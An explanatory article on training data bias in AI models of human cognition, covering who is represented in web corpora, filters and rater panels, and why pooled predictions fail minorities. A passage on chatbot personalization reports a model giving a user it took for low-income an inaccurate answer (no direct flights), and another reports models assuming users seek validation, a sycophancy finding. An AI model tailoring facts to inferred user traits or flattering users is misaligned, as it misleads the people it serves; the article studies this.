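# Training data bias in AI models of human cognition and their reliability across populations

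## What is an AI model of human cognition, and what would make it biased?

A model of human cognition takes a description of a situation and predicts what a person would think, choose or say. For decades psychologists built such models by hand, usually a separate one for each kind of task. Researchers now also build them from large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. This text, and the data from psychology experiments that researchers add to it, come far more from some kinds of people than from others. A model trained on this material has training data bias if it makes larger errors about the people the material under-represents.

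### Three things called a model of cognition

The term "AI model of human cognition" applies most literally to a system trained on data from psychology experiments. Researchers write out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what appeared on the screen and which keys the participant pressed. They then train a language model to give high probability to those key presses. The result is a cognitive foundation model, a single general model that predicts what participants do across many experiments. Centaur, the best known, learned from 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript of this kind, in which the participant has to press E if a word exists in English and R if it does not, and presses R for "seaplane". The model should predict R here,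 even though the correct answer is E.

A model can predict a choice without explaining it. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models of this sort and concluded that they are not theories of cognition, because they specify no mechanism that produces a choice. The models do provide an estimate of how much of people's behaviour in a given task is predictable.

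Other researchers use a general language model as a simulated participant, asking it to answer a survey or take a test in place of a person. The answers depend on which version of the model they use. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that are correct. Binz and colleagues compared the two versions on records of human behaviour from hundreds of experiments and found that post-training made the predictions slightly but consistently worse. They suggest that this may be because people reason with shortcuts and make errors, and training for correct answers may overwrite those patterns.

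In persona prompting, researchers try to make a simulated participant resemble a particular person by giving the model facts such as age, nationality or diagnosis and asking it to answer as that person. The prompt may be written as a short interview in which the person gives their age as 35 before starting the task. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes the method's appeal where recruiting real participants is slow or expensive. It is doubtful that the method helps much in simulating individuals. When Binz and colleagues added such facts to the transcripts, predictions of individual responses hardly changed, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) also reports no consistent overall gain on American survey data, and a noticeable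 loss of accuracy for some subgroups with few respondents.

A chatbot can also contain a model of human cognition that nobody requested, in the form of a representation of its user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, during conversations. The classifiers identified the user's age group, gender, education and social class with at least 94 percent accuracy. Changing the chatbot's representation of the user also changed its answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it offered both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the representation to low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights. Language models wrote the classifiers' training conversations by role-play, so the classifiers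 may partly have learned how a language model portrays a poor or elderly user.

Later work varied the hints in a conversation instead. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, prepared matched conversations that ended with a request for five films. Some contained hints about the user, such as a mention of playground games, and others had neutral filler in the same places. Hints of a child shifted the recommendations in all five models tested, as did hints of a Black user. Hints of an adult shifted them in only two models, and hints of a white user in none. One reading is that, without hints, these models already tailor their answers to roughly a white adult. Consistent with this reading on age, *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that most of the models it covers gave more adult-like responses when the text contained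 no clue to the user's age.

A model's assumptions about a person can concern things other than demographics, such as what the person wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user wanted. For questions about personal conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". But people expect objective information more often when they ask an AI than when they ask another person the same question. Cheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the models' training on conversations between humans.

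### What counts as bias

For these models, the useful meaning of bias is error that differs systematically between groups, which is narrower than the everyday meaning, often prejudice. Suppose a model predicts how many words people will remember from a ten-word list. If it predicts one word too many for everybody, it is inaccurate but not biased in this sense. If it is right about thirty-year-olds but predicts two words too many for seventy-five-year-olds, it is biased, however accurate it is on average. The difference is systematic if it would remain when researchers tested more people of each age, which means it isn't due to chance in sampling.

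Under this definition, a model that correctly predicts a real difference between groups is not biased. A larger raw error for one group does not always indicate bias either, because some behaviour is unpredictable. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey that asked about 2,000 people the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. They estimated that 39 percent of the variation around the average answers was noise, which did not carry over between the two surveys. If one group's answers are noisier than another's, even a perfect model will predict that group less well. A fair comparison measures the model's score for each group against that group's noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how inconsistently the group answers.

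A model can also err by predicting a group's behaviour badly, portraying the group as a stereotype, or working badly for members of the group who use it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) similarly distinguishes representational harm, which is unfair or demeaning portrayal, from capability fairness, which is performance that is equal across groups or differs only for a justifiable reason. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) adds that poor service includes the extra time and effort some people must spend to make a product work as well for them as it does for others.

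A film-streaming service may predict almost perfectly which cartoon a seven-year-old will play next and still serve her badly, because its search box returns nothing when she misspells the title. An engineer who checked only the predictions would miss this problem.

### How researchers score accuracy

Predictions of individual choices are usually scored by negative log-likelihood. Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to each option. If it gave probability *p* to the option the person then chose, its score for that choice is −ln(*p*), measured in nats. Lower scores are better, and a confident wrong prediction scores much worse than an uncertain one. The score is 0.22 nats if the model gave the chosen option a probability of 0.8, 0.69 if it gave 0.5 (a coin toss between two options), and 2.30 if it gave 0.1.

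Researchers then average over many choices. One small model that Oh and Gobet trained scored 0.731 before it learned from psychology experiments and 0.528 afterwards. The drop means that the probability the model typically gave to what people did rose from about 48 to about 59 percent.

Surveys need other measures, because a researcher may care more about a group's answers than about any one person's. Ahn and colleagues separate three things a model can match: the average answer to each question, the spread of answers around that average, and each person's own departure from the average, which is much harder to match. Shuffling the predictions for a question among the participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged, but would assign each prediction to the wrong person.

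The gap between these levels is large in practice. Across four public datasets, Ahn and colleagues found that language models predicted individuals slightly worse than a rule that predicts the average of the other participants' answers for each person. In three of the four, the simulated answers to a typical question also spread only about half to two thirds as widely as the human ones. This is one form of flattening, or showing a group as more uniform than it is. Further training on human answers raised the spread in one dataset from 63 to 93 percent of the human figure, but the model became worse at predicting which person would give which answer. A realistic spread of answers is therefore no evidence that the predictions for individuals are right. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 empirical studies of simulated participants and found that 35 had checked only the averages.

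In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia (2026) ran a comparable test on the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, and found simulated respondents more useful for estimating the distribution of answers than for predicting individuals' answers. They did best on common patterns of response and worst on subjective, varied or rare ones, so people whose answers are unusual for the sample are the most likely to be misrepresented.

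Experiments need another score because they usually measure a difference between conditions. Suppose that adding a photograph to a charity's letter raises the average gift from 10 dollars to 14, and a model predicts a rise from 20 to 24. The model overestimates both amounts by 10 dollars but predicts the 4-dollar effect exactly. Researchers therefore check whether the simulated effect has the same direction as the human effect and a similar size. But the human effect is measured in a particular group of people, and an effect that is strong in one population can be missing in another.

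### The precedent in psychology

The Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, varies in strength across populations. Two lines of equal length look unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. In the 1960s, researchers measured in 16 societies how much longer one line had to be before people judged the two equal. American undergraduates needed a difference of about a fifth, the largest of any group, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no illusion. A model that reproduced the American result would score perfectly when tested on American data but mispredict how the San see the lines.

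Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued in *The weirdest people in the world?* that psychologists routinely drew conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cited an earlier analysis by the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Of the people studied, 68 percent lived in the United States and 96 percent in Western industrialized countries, which held 12 percent of the world's population. In the premier journal of social psychology, 67 percent of the American samples consisted only of undergraduates taking psychology courses. An American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

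A narrow sample does little harm if people hardly vary in the trait being studied, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative evidence and found that WEIRD participants were often at the edge of that range. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Players in industrialized societies typically offered 40 to 50 percent and often rejected offers below 30 percent. In some of the smallest societies, players made low offers and nobody rejected them. Theorists had taken the pattern in industrialized societies as a trait of the species and built an evolutionary account of it in which reputation played a central part.

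Henrich and colleagues imagined instead that all the data had come from the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. Theorists would then have seen no need to include reputation in their account, and other researchers would have worried at once about generalizing from such an unusual people. On these measures, the Tsimane were about as representative of humanity as Americans, though at the opposite end of the range.

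Those who made the argument acknowledged that it has limits. They expected people everywhere to share much of their psychology, and objected only that the available samples could not show which parts. Recruiting participants abroad does not solve this problem if they are students. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) used survey data from nearly 269,000 people in 95 countries and found that highly educated people were culturally closer to WEIRD countries than their less educated compatriots were. The worry now extends to language models. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found that the models' answers on psychological tests most resemble those of WEIRD populations.

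### Neurotypical, neurodivergent and "atypical"

Minds also differ within a society. A neurodivergent person's mind differs from the majority pattern, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia, while a neurotypical person's mind fits it. Autistic activists and others collectively developed the ideas behind these words in the 1990s, according to *An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity*, and the activist Kassiane Asasumasu coined "neurodivergent" in the 2000s.

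Scholars distinguish neurotypical from neurodivergent people in two ways. *A transdiagnostic approach to neurodiversity in a representative population sample* describes a usage based on frequency, in which more common profiles are neurotypical and less common ones are neurodivergent. Praslova (2026), in *Fair foundations*, bases the distinction on prevailing norms and allows "neurodivergent" to also cover anxiety, the after-effects of brain injury and giftedness. The two approaches can classify the same condition differently, since a condition such as anxiety may be common and still depart from what a society expects. Praslova calls the neurotypical range "a cultural moving target" and remarks that Viking raiders and present-day Canadians would hardly have agreed on what a normal mind is.

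Praslova also recommends "neurodivergent" over "atypical", out of respect for what many in these communities prefer. There is also a statistical reason to be careful with "atypical". It describes someone far from the middle of a sample, so who counts as atypical depends on the sample. American undergraduates were the typical participants in psychology's journals but outliers in the 16-society comparison of the Müller-Lyer illusion. A pupil who reads slowly is unusual in most classrooms but ordinary in a school for dyslexic children. For a language model, the sample is the training corpus, the text or other data from which it learns. A way of thinking can be rare in the corpus because few of the people who share it wrote any of the text.

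## How does training data decide which people a model learns about?

A language model can learn about a way of thinking only if somebody wrote about it, a crawler or a researcher collected the text, and the developer's filters kept it. Post-training then adjusts the model toward the judgments of another group, the people who rate its answers. Each stage leaves some people out, and later stages rarely add them back. Counting who is in the data shows what a model could have learned from, but finding out whether it errs about the people who are missing requires testing the model itself.

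### Who writes the web

Many large corpora begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and shares them for free. Each of its roughly monthly crawls holds more than two billion pages. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

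English takes up a far larger share of these crawls than of the world's speakers. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) report in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that English accounted for 42.1 percent of Common Crawl's pages and 18.5 percent of the world's speakers, while Chinese accounted for 5.6 percent of the pages and 14.3 percent of the speakers. English therefore had nearly six times as many pages per speaker as Chinese.

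Part of this gap seems to come from how pages are collected rather than how much people write in each language. OBDILCI, an observatory that tracks languages on the internet, estimates in *WWW state of multilingualism* that about 20 percent of all web pages are in English and 19 percent are in Chinese. If that is roughly right, Chinese speakers publish a great deal that Common Crawl does not collect. The crawler prioritizes pages near the core of the web's network of links, which may favor English. Common Crawl acknowledges the imbalance and asks volunteers for web addresses in other languages. By September 2025, 67 people had helped it add more than 4,700, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). The crawler can follow links from each address, but this is still a small start compared with billions of pages.

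Few developers publish the final mix of languages in their training data, so researchers have to estimate it. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) did this by having several downloadable models generate 100,000 passages each and recording which languages they used. By this measure, widely used models were strongly skewed toward English. The method assumes that the mix of languages a model writes in unprompted reflects the mix in its training data.

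English web text does not come evenly from the world's English speakers. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, an English corpus that Google had filtered from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of the pages they sampled. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, about 34 were hosted in India, one in the Philippines and fewer than one in Pakistan or Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so these figures probably understate how much Indians and Nigerians write, but foreign hosting is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

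Training corpora commonly include Wikipedia, whose editors worldwide are 80 percent men and 14 percent women. Among American editors, 3 percent are Black and 3.2 percent are Hispanic, compared with 14.2 and 19.5 percent of the US population. *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (Wiki Education, 2025) reports these figures. Wiki Education recruits students to edit Wikipedia, so it has an interest in the gap, but the editor figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation's own surveys.

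Training corpora have drawn on the discussion site Reddit both for text and for judgments about which text to include. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, its 2019 model, by collecting web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit's users therefore influenced what the model learned from, even when they hadn't written it. In 2016, 71 percent of those users were men. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) found that 26 percent of American adults used the site, up from 18 percent four years earlier, and by 2026 the gender gap had narrowed, with 27 percent of men and 23 percent of women using it. Use still varies widely by age and education. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 40 percent of adults under 30 used Reddit, compared with 6 percent of those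 65 and over, as did 36 percent of college graduates, compared with 12 percent of people who had not gone beyond high school. These figures count anyone who ever uses the site, and those who post may be a narrower group.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that in August 2026 about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was higher in English than in other languages. It was 11.6 percent on the most central websites and 27.5 percent on the least connected ones, where small businesses, local clubs and individuals publish. AI text is therefore spreading fastest where ordinary people would otherwise write for themselves. The estimate does not separate light editing from full generation, however, and an edited page can still express its owner's thoughts.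 Some developers also add AI-generated text to training data on purpose. According to Wilson and colleagues, it made up around 40 percent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train a model called Phi-4.

### People known through others' writing

A corpus can contain many pages in a group's language that the group didn't write. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70 percent of these, more than half the documents come from Bible websites or from Wikipedia and related sites. A model can learn a language's vocabulary and grammar from a translated Bible, but it will learn little about how its speakers today bargain, joke or raise children. The number of languages in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to how many peoples' thinking it records.

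Young children write almost nothing online, so most of what a corpus contains about them must come from parents, teachers, clinicians and novelists. These adults record children selectively. A father might post that his four-year-old thinks the moon is following the car, because the remark is funny, but leave out the ordinary things she said that day. He probably tidies her grammar too. A model trained on such posts learns what adults notice about children, which may differ a good deal from what children usually think. It is hard to measure how much of this text a corpus holds because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, web text often comes with no information about its authors.

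Autistic adults write online, often about their own lives, so the issue for them is what proportion of the text about autism is theirs. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, state that models learn about autism from outsiders' clinical accounts, which treat it as a deficit. They describe autistic people's own writing as including frustration, dark humor and direct criticism of institutions. However, they base their claim about training data on earlier studies and did not count documents themselves. The claim is plausible, given how much medical and parenting advice the web contains, but it remains an inference.

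### What the filters remove

Raw web text is so full of menus, pornography and repeated legal notices that developers could not sensibly train on all of it. The developers who built C4 filtered it with simple rules. They dropped every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, every document with fewer than five sentences, and every document that a language detector rated less than 99 percent likely to be English. They also dropped every document that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. The punctuation rule alone would remove a story that a seven-year-old wrote without periods.

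Dodge and colleagues measured the effect of the word list by comparing C4 with a version built without it. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or about 8 percent, but 21 percent of the text. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept, as expected when a single listed word anywhere on a page is enough to remove it. A word list also cannot distinguish an insult from the same word used by the people it describes, or pornography from a support forum. The list disproportionately removed documents in African American English and documents about LGBTQ+ identities.

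For its 2020 model, GPT-3, OpenAI instead used a classifier that scored web pages by their resemblance to text the company already trusted. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description, training it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

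The classifier's scores also varied with subject and style. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points when subject and length were held constant. That effect is small, but it is a drawback for models of cognition because people mostly report their own thoughts in the first person. The scores did not match the factual reliability of news sources or the award of literary prizes, which weakens the argument that the filter simply measures good writing.

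The study compared the neighborhoods of schools rather than individual writers, and it used a copy of OpenAI's filter, so it does not show how much text by poorer or rural people was removed from GPT-3's training data. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a sample closer to the web as a whole, using 10.3 million self-descriptions by website creators. They applied ten filters to the sites and found that some quality classifiers in effect filtered by subject matter, and that language detectors could miss English pages from some regions.

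These results describe particular older filters, and newer corpora select text differently. For *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented multilingual model, the developers kept only the 10 or 33 percent of documents with the highest quality scores in 20 widely used languages, such as Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. In other languages, such as Icelandic, they sampled at random from the same collection, so quality scores did not affect selection at this stage. Researchers would need to run a new test to find out whether the scores favor the prosperous, as those of GPT-3's filter did. Repetition matters too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that over half the documents in several popular corpora appear more than once. Unless developers remove the copies, a widely reposted article counts several times in training and a personal page only once.

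### Why children's own words are scarce

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law, requires online services to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to those that know a user is a child. Many general platforms, including Reddit, bar anyone under 13. COPPA does not ban every use of text that a child wrote. It affects training corpora mostly indirectly, by reducing the number of public places where children may write.

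The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, tightened its rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to meet most of the new requirements. Companies now need separate parental consent before they pass a child's personal information to a third party, unless the service cannot work without sharing it. The Commission said this exception does not cover training AI. A homework app that wanted to sell its pupils' essays to an AI developer would therefore have to ask parents for that specific permission, and many would presumably refuse. The rule also bars companies from keeping children's information indefinitely.

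There are good reasons to restrict the use of children's writing as training data. A nine-year-old cannot judge what it means for her diary to enter a corpus that companies will copy for years, and developers have no reliable way to remove one text's influence from a trained model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that some widely used corpora contain email addresses and other personal details, so the risk of exposure is real. But under these restrictions, models learn about childhood mainly from adults' descriptions of it, even though children use products built on those models.

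Gururangan and colleagues ran into this conflict. They had a rare large collection of articles by teenagers too old for COPPA to cover. Because the writers were minors, the researchers used the articles only to test the filter, not to train a model, and did not release the text. That choice was defensible, and it shows how protecting young people can keep their words out of models even when no law requires it. Developmental psychologists have long avoided the conflict by recording children's speech with parents' permission, but these recordings are tiny compared with a web corpus and come from families willing to join a study.

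### Who rates the answers

In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), which rises as A's score increases relative to B's. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. In the simplest version, an answer to a given question gets the same score no matter who asks.

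Suppose 90 percent of raters choose a warm, chatty answer over a blunt, literal one 80 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent choose it 20 percent of the time. Together they choose the chatty answer in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of comparisons. The reward model will score it higher by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, and training will push the assistant toward chattiness with everyone.

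Recruiting more raters from the minority shrinks the gap in scores but may not reverse it. If they make up 40 percent of the panel, the gap falls to 0.24 and the chatty answer still wins 56 percent of comparisons. Pooling can also favor the smaller group. If the majority only slightly preferred the chatty answer, choosing it 52 percent of the time, the original 10 percent minority would be enough to make the literal answer win.

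Developers seldom say much about who their raters are. An early exception was *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It describes about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI selected them partly for how closely their judgments matched those of its researchers.

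Much data labeling takes place in poorer countries. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, who reported low pay and a lack of compensation for viewing graphic content. Yet the finished models do not seem to lean toward Kenyan opinions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which models trained on human feedback shifted toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. If that finding holds generally, where the raters live cannot fully explain the models' opinions. Companies write the instructions and choose raters who follow them well, so the raters may be applying their employer's preferences as much as their own. To test this, researchers would need ratings accompanied by the instructions and the rater's background.

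Rizvi and colleagues, citing earlier work, argue that pooled preference data disproportionately reflects neurotypical and able-bodied viewpoints. But their own study shows how hard it would be to add "the autistic view". Two autistic adults independently judged 100 sentences for ableism toward autistic people and disagreed on 52 of them, so one autistic rater on a panel would have contributed only their own opinion.

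### Who takes part in the experiments

Cognitive foundation models also need records of what people did in experiments, and recruitment determines who appears in them, as crawling does for text. Researchers now run many experiments online with paid panels such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which admit only adults. Experiments with English instructions usually require fluent English, and those that time key presses require a computer with a keyboard. These panels cover more ages and occupations than a psychology department's undergraduates do, but they still miss people who are offline, read with difficulty or dislike repetitive tasks on a screen.

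A large number of participants, such as Centaur's, can hide these gaps because it doesn't measure how many kinds of people took part. If a developer adds ten more experiments from the same panel, the training data will cover ten new tasks but much the same population, including some of the same volunteers.

After the experiment, researchers commonly exclude participants who appear inattentive, for example because they failed a trick question, answered implausibly fast or made too many errors. This is meant to remove people who press keys at random and add only noise, but it may also remove people with ADHD, a tremor or poor eyesight who were trying hard.

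A study might have 100 participants without ADHD and 10 with it, and exclude anyone who misses more than a tenth of the trials. If this removes 5 of the first group and 4 of the second, the share of participants with ADHD falls from 9.1 to 5.9 percent. The six who remain are also the ones whose attention was steadiest, so a model trained on the remaining data would underestimate how much ADHD affects the task. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because shared datasets often leave out both the excluded participants and the diagnoses of those who stayed.

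### From skewed data to skewed behavior

Scarcity in the data should affect what a model learns, because each training passage adjusts the model's internal settings so that it predicts that passage a little better. A pattern that appears a thousand times as often therefore gets, on average, a thousand times as much of the total adjustment. Badhe and colleagues explain that a model can often lower its average error on rare facts by guessing something generic. For example, "peasant" is a good guess for someone known only to have been born in eighteenth-century France.

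But a small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. A group that wrote one thousandth of a trillion-token corpus contributed a billion tokens, or about 750 million English words. Reading them at an hour a day would take more than a century. Badhe and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models lose less rare knowledge. A group's small share of the corpus is therefore a reason to test a model on that group, and the model may do well or badly.

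The clearest effects of training data that researchers have found are differences between languages. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* reports that models trained mostly on English do substantially worse in other languages, even on mathematics problems, whose answers are the same in every language. This lower ability does not show that the models misjudge how speakers of those languages think.

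Dodge and colleagues tried to trace one social bias in a model to its training data. They gave 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, which Google had trained on C4. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 percent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's articles from *The New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the choice of sources could plausibly change what a model learns. But the match between C4 and the model's answers is a correlation, and UnifiedQA had also learned from other data. Showing that the text caused the bias would require training two models on corpora that differed only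 in that text and asking both the same questions.

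## Why can a model be accurate on average and wrong about a minority?

A model can mispredict a small group even if its training data record everyone's behavior accurately and in the right proportions. Training minimizes the average error, which a small group barely affects. If nothing in the model's input distinguishes the group's members from everyone else, the model has the lowest average error when it predicts a blend of everyone's behavior, which is close to what the majority does.

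### What a pooled prediction costs each group

Suppose 95 percent of people pick option A over option B with probability 0.8, and the other 5 percent pick it with probability 0.2. The model receives the same task description for everyone, so it has to give A a single probability, *q*. Overall, people pick A in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77 percent of cases. The model's average negative log-likelihood is therefore −0.77 ln(*q*) − 0.23 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is 0.77. With any number of groups and options, the best single prediction is the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares of the data.

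Because people in both groups vary, even a model that used the correct probability for each group would score 0.50 nats for either. The pooled prediction adds an extra loss equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If members of a group choose option *x* with probability *P*(*x*), and the mixture gives that option probability *M*(*x*), the divergence is

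*D*(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*M*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over the options. It is zero if the group behaves exactly as the mixture predicts and positive otherwise. For the majority it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.77) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.23), or about 0.003 nats. For the minority it is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.77) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.23), or about 0.73.

| | Share of population | Best possible score (nats) | Score of pooled prediction | Extra loss |
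|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Minority | 5% | 0.50 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

A coin toss would score 0.69 nats, so this model does worse than guessing for the minority. Yet its overall score is within 0.04 nats of the best possible, and a researcher who saw only the overall score would have little reason to suspect a problem.

The average extra loss is the sum of each group's extra loss multiplied by its share. A group's extra loss therefore cannot exceed the average divided by the group's share, which here is 0.039/0.05, or 0.78 nats. This limit is higher for smaller groups, so a good average guarantees less about them. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for models that sort cases into two classes.

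Balancing the data does not solve the problem. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups would predict 0.5, with an extra loss of 0.19 nats for each group. Its predictions would improve for the minority but worsen for the majority, and they would be no better than a coin toss for either. To predict both groups well, the model needs information about who is choosing.

### Group labels and earlier choices

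If each record states the person's group, the model can learn a separate probability for each group, and with enough data the extra loss disappears. The average score improves by only 0.04 nats, though. Binz and colleagues found that adding demographic facts to transcripts hardly changed predictions, but that result is an average, so predictions for a few people could still have improved a lot.

A person's earlier choices can partly replace a label. The odds start at 19 to 1 that someone belongs to the majority. Members of the minority pick B four times as often as members of the majority, so each B quadruples the odds that the person belongs to the minority. After three Bs, the odds are 64 to 19 in favor of the minority, and the model should lower its probability for A from 77 to 34 percent. Cognitive foundation models can use this information because their input is a running transcript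 of each session. But earlier choices can't help with the first question, and they help with later ones only if people who depart from the majority on one question tend to do so on the next.

Post-training on pooled human ratings usually lacks what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls "hidden context", which includes the rater's identity. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that averaging over raters also discards information about which choices came from the same person. Some of this information may be recoverable. In a toy experiment in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a model with two components recovered the preferences of two simulated raters from data that did not identify who had made each choice. But the researchers knew in advance that there were two raters, and nobody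 knows how many kinds of people a real panel contains.

A demographic label can also make a prediction worse if the training data misrepresent the group. Suppose 15 percent of 80-year-olds have dementia and recall two words from a list, while the rest recall five. The true average is 4.55 words. If 90 percent of what the training corpus contains about memory at that age concerns people with dementia, a persona prompt that gives the age as 80 would lead the model to predict 2.3. Without the age, it might have predicted six, the figure for younger adults, which is closer.

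*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes this kind of error by treating a demographic group as a mixture of smaller communities. A person or language model estimating the group's views may give these communities the wrong weights. On this view, a stereotype gives too much weight to the members others write about most. A model with plenty of data from the group itself could learn the right weights and how to distinguish, for example, a healthy 80-year-old from one with dementia, but a model with little data can only apply the same description to everyone in the group.

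### Four causes that need different cures

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that the phrase "biased data" covers too many problems to suggest a solution. In its hypothetical example, an engineer's smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model rates few women as suitable for a job. He adds records of women too, but nothing changes, because the model learned from human ratings of the candidates and the new ratings had the same slant as the old ones. For models of cognition, at least four causes of such errors are worth separating.

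The simplest reason is that the training data includes too few people from the minority, so the model's estimates for them depend heavily on which individuals happened to take part. As Suresh and Guttag note, this can affect a group that makes up 5 percent of the population even when the sample is perfectly representative. The remedy is to recruit more people from that group, since adding more of the majority brings diminishing returns. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) argues that targeted recruitment may help when a gap in accuracy comes from small samples, but that if the available information predicts one group's outcomes less well than another's, developers can equalize the errors only by measuring something new or by making the model worse.

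It can be hard to tell which situation applies. *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* describes models that predicted when people would return to drinking. The models did worse for non-white or Hispanic participants, who numbered only 20 (13 percent of the sample), and the researchers thought the lack of diversity had likely contributed. But the models also did worse for people below the poverty line, who made up 32 percent of the sample, so scarcity is a less convincing explanation for that gap.

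Examples written by outsiders need a different fix, because a million more parents' posts about toddlers may not bring a model any closer to what toddlers think. Developers would need records of the toddlers' own words and choices. Even when members of a group can describe themselves, one member's account of the group is not necessarily more accurate than an outsider's. *From Fallback to Frontline* argues that one member's estimate of the group's views is noisy because it depends on that person's experience and mood. A language model can come closer than that member to the average view of a large, varied group if the model's systematic error is small enough. Averaging many members' estimates removes much of their noise.

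A test can also measure something different in another group. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whatever their group: P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability). The Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test for dementia, does not reliably meet this condition. According to *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies*, it often wrongly indicates impairment in people from under-represented racial groups and people with less education, because some questions depend on culture or schooling. A model could predict these scores perfectly and still be wrong about who has dementia. More data would not expose the mistake, because the scores researchers use to check the model contain it too. Researchers would need a fairer test or independent evidence, such as a clinical examination.

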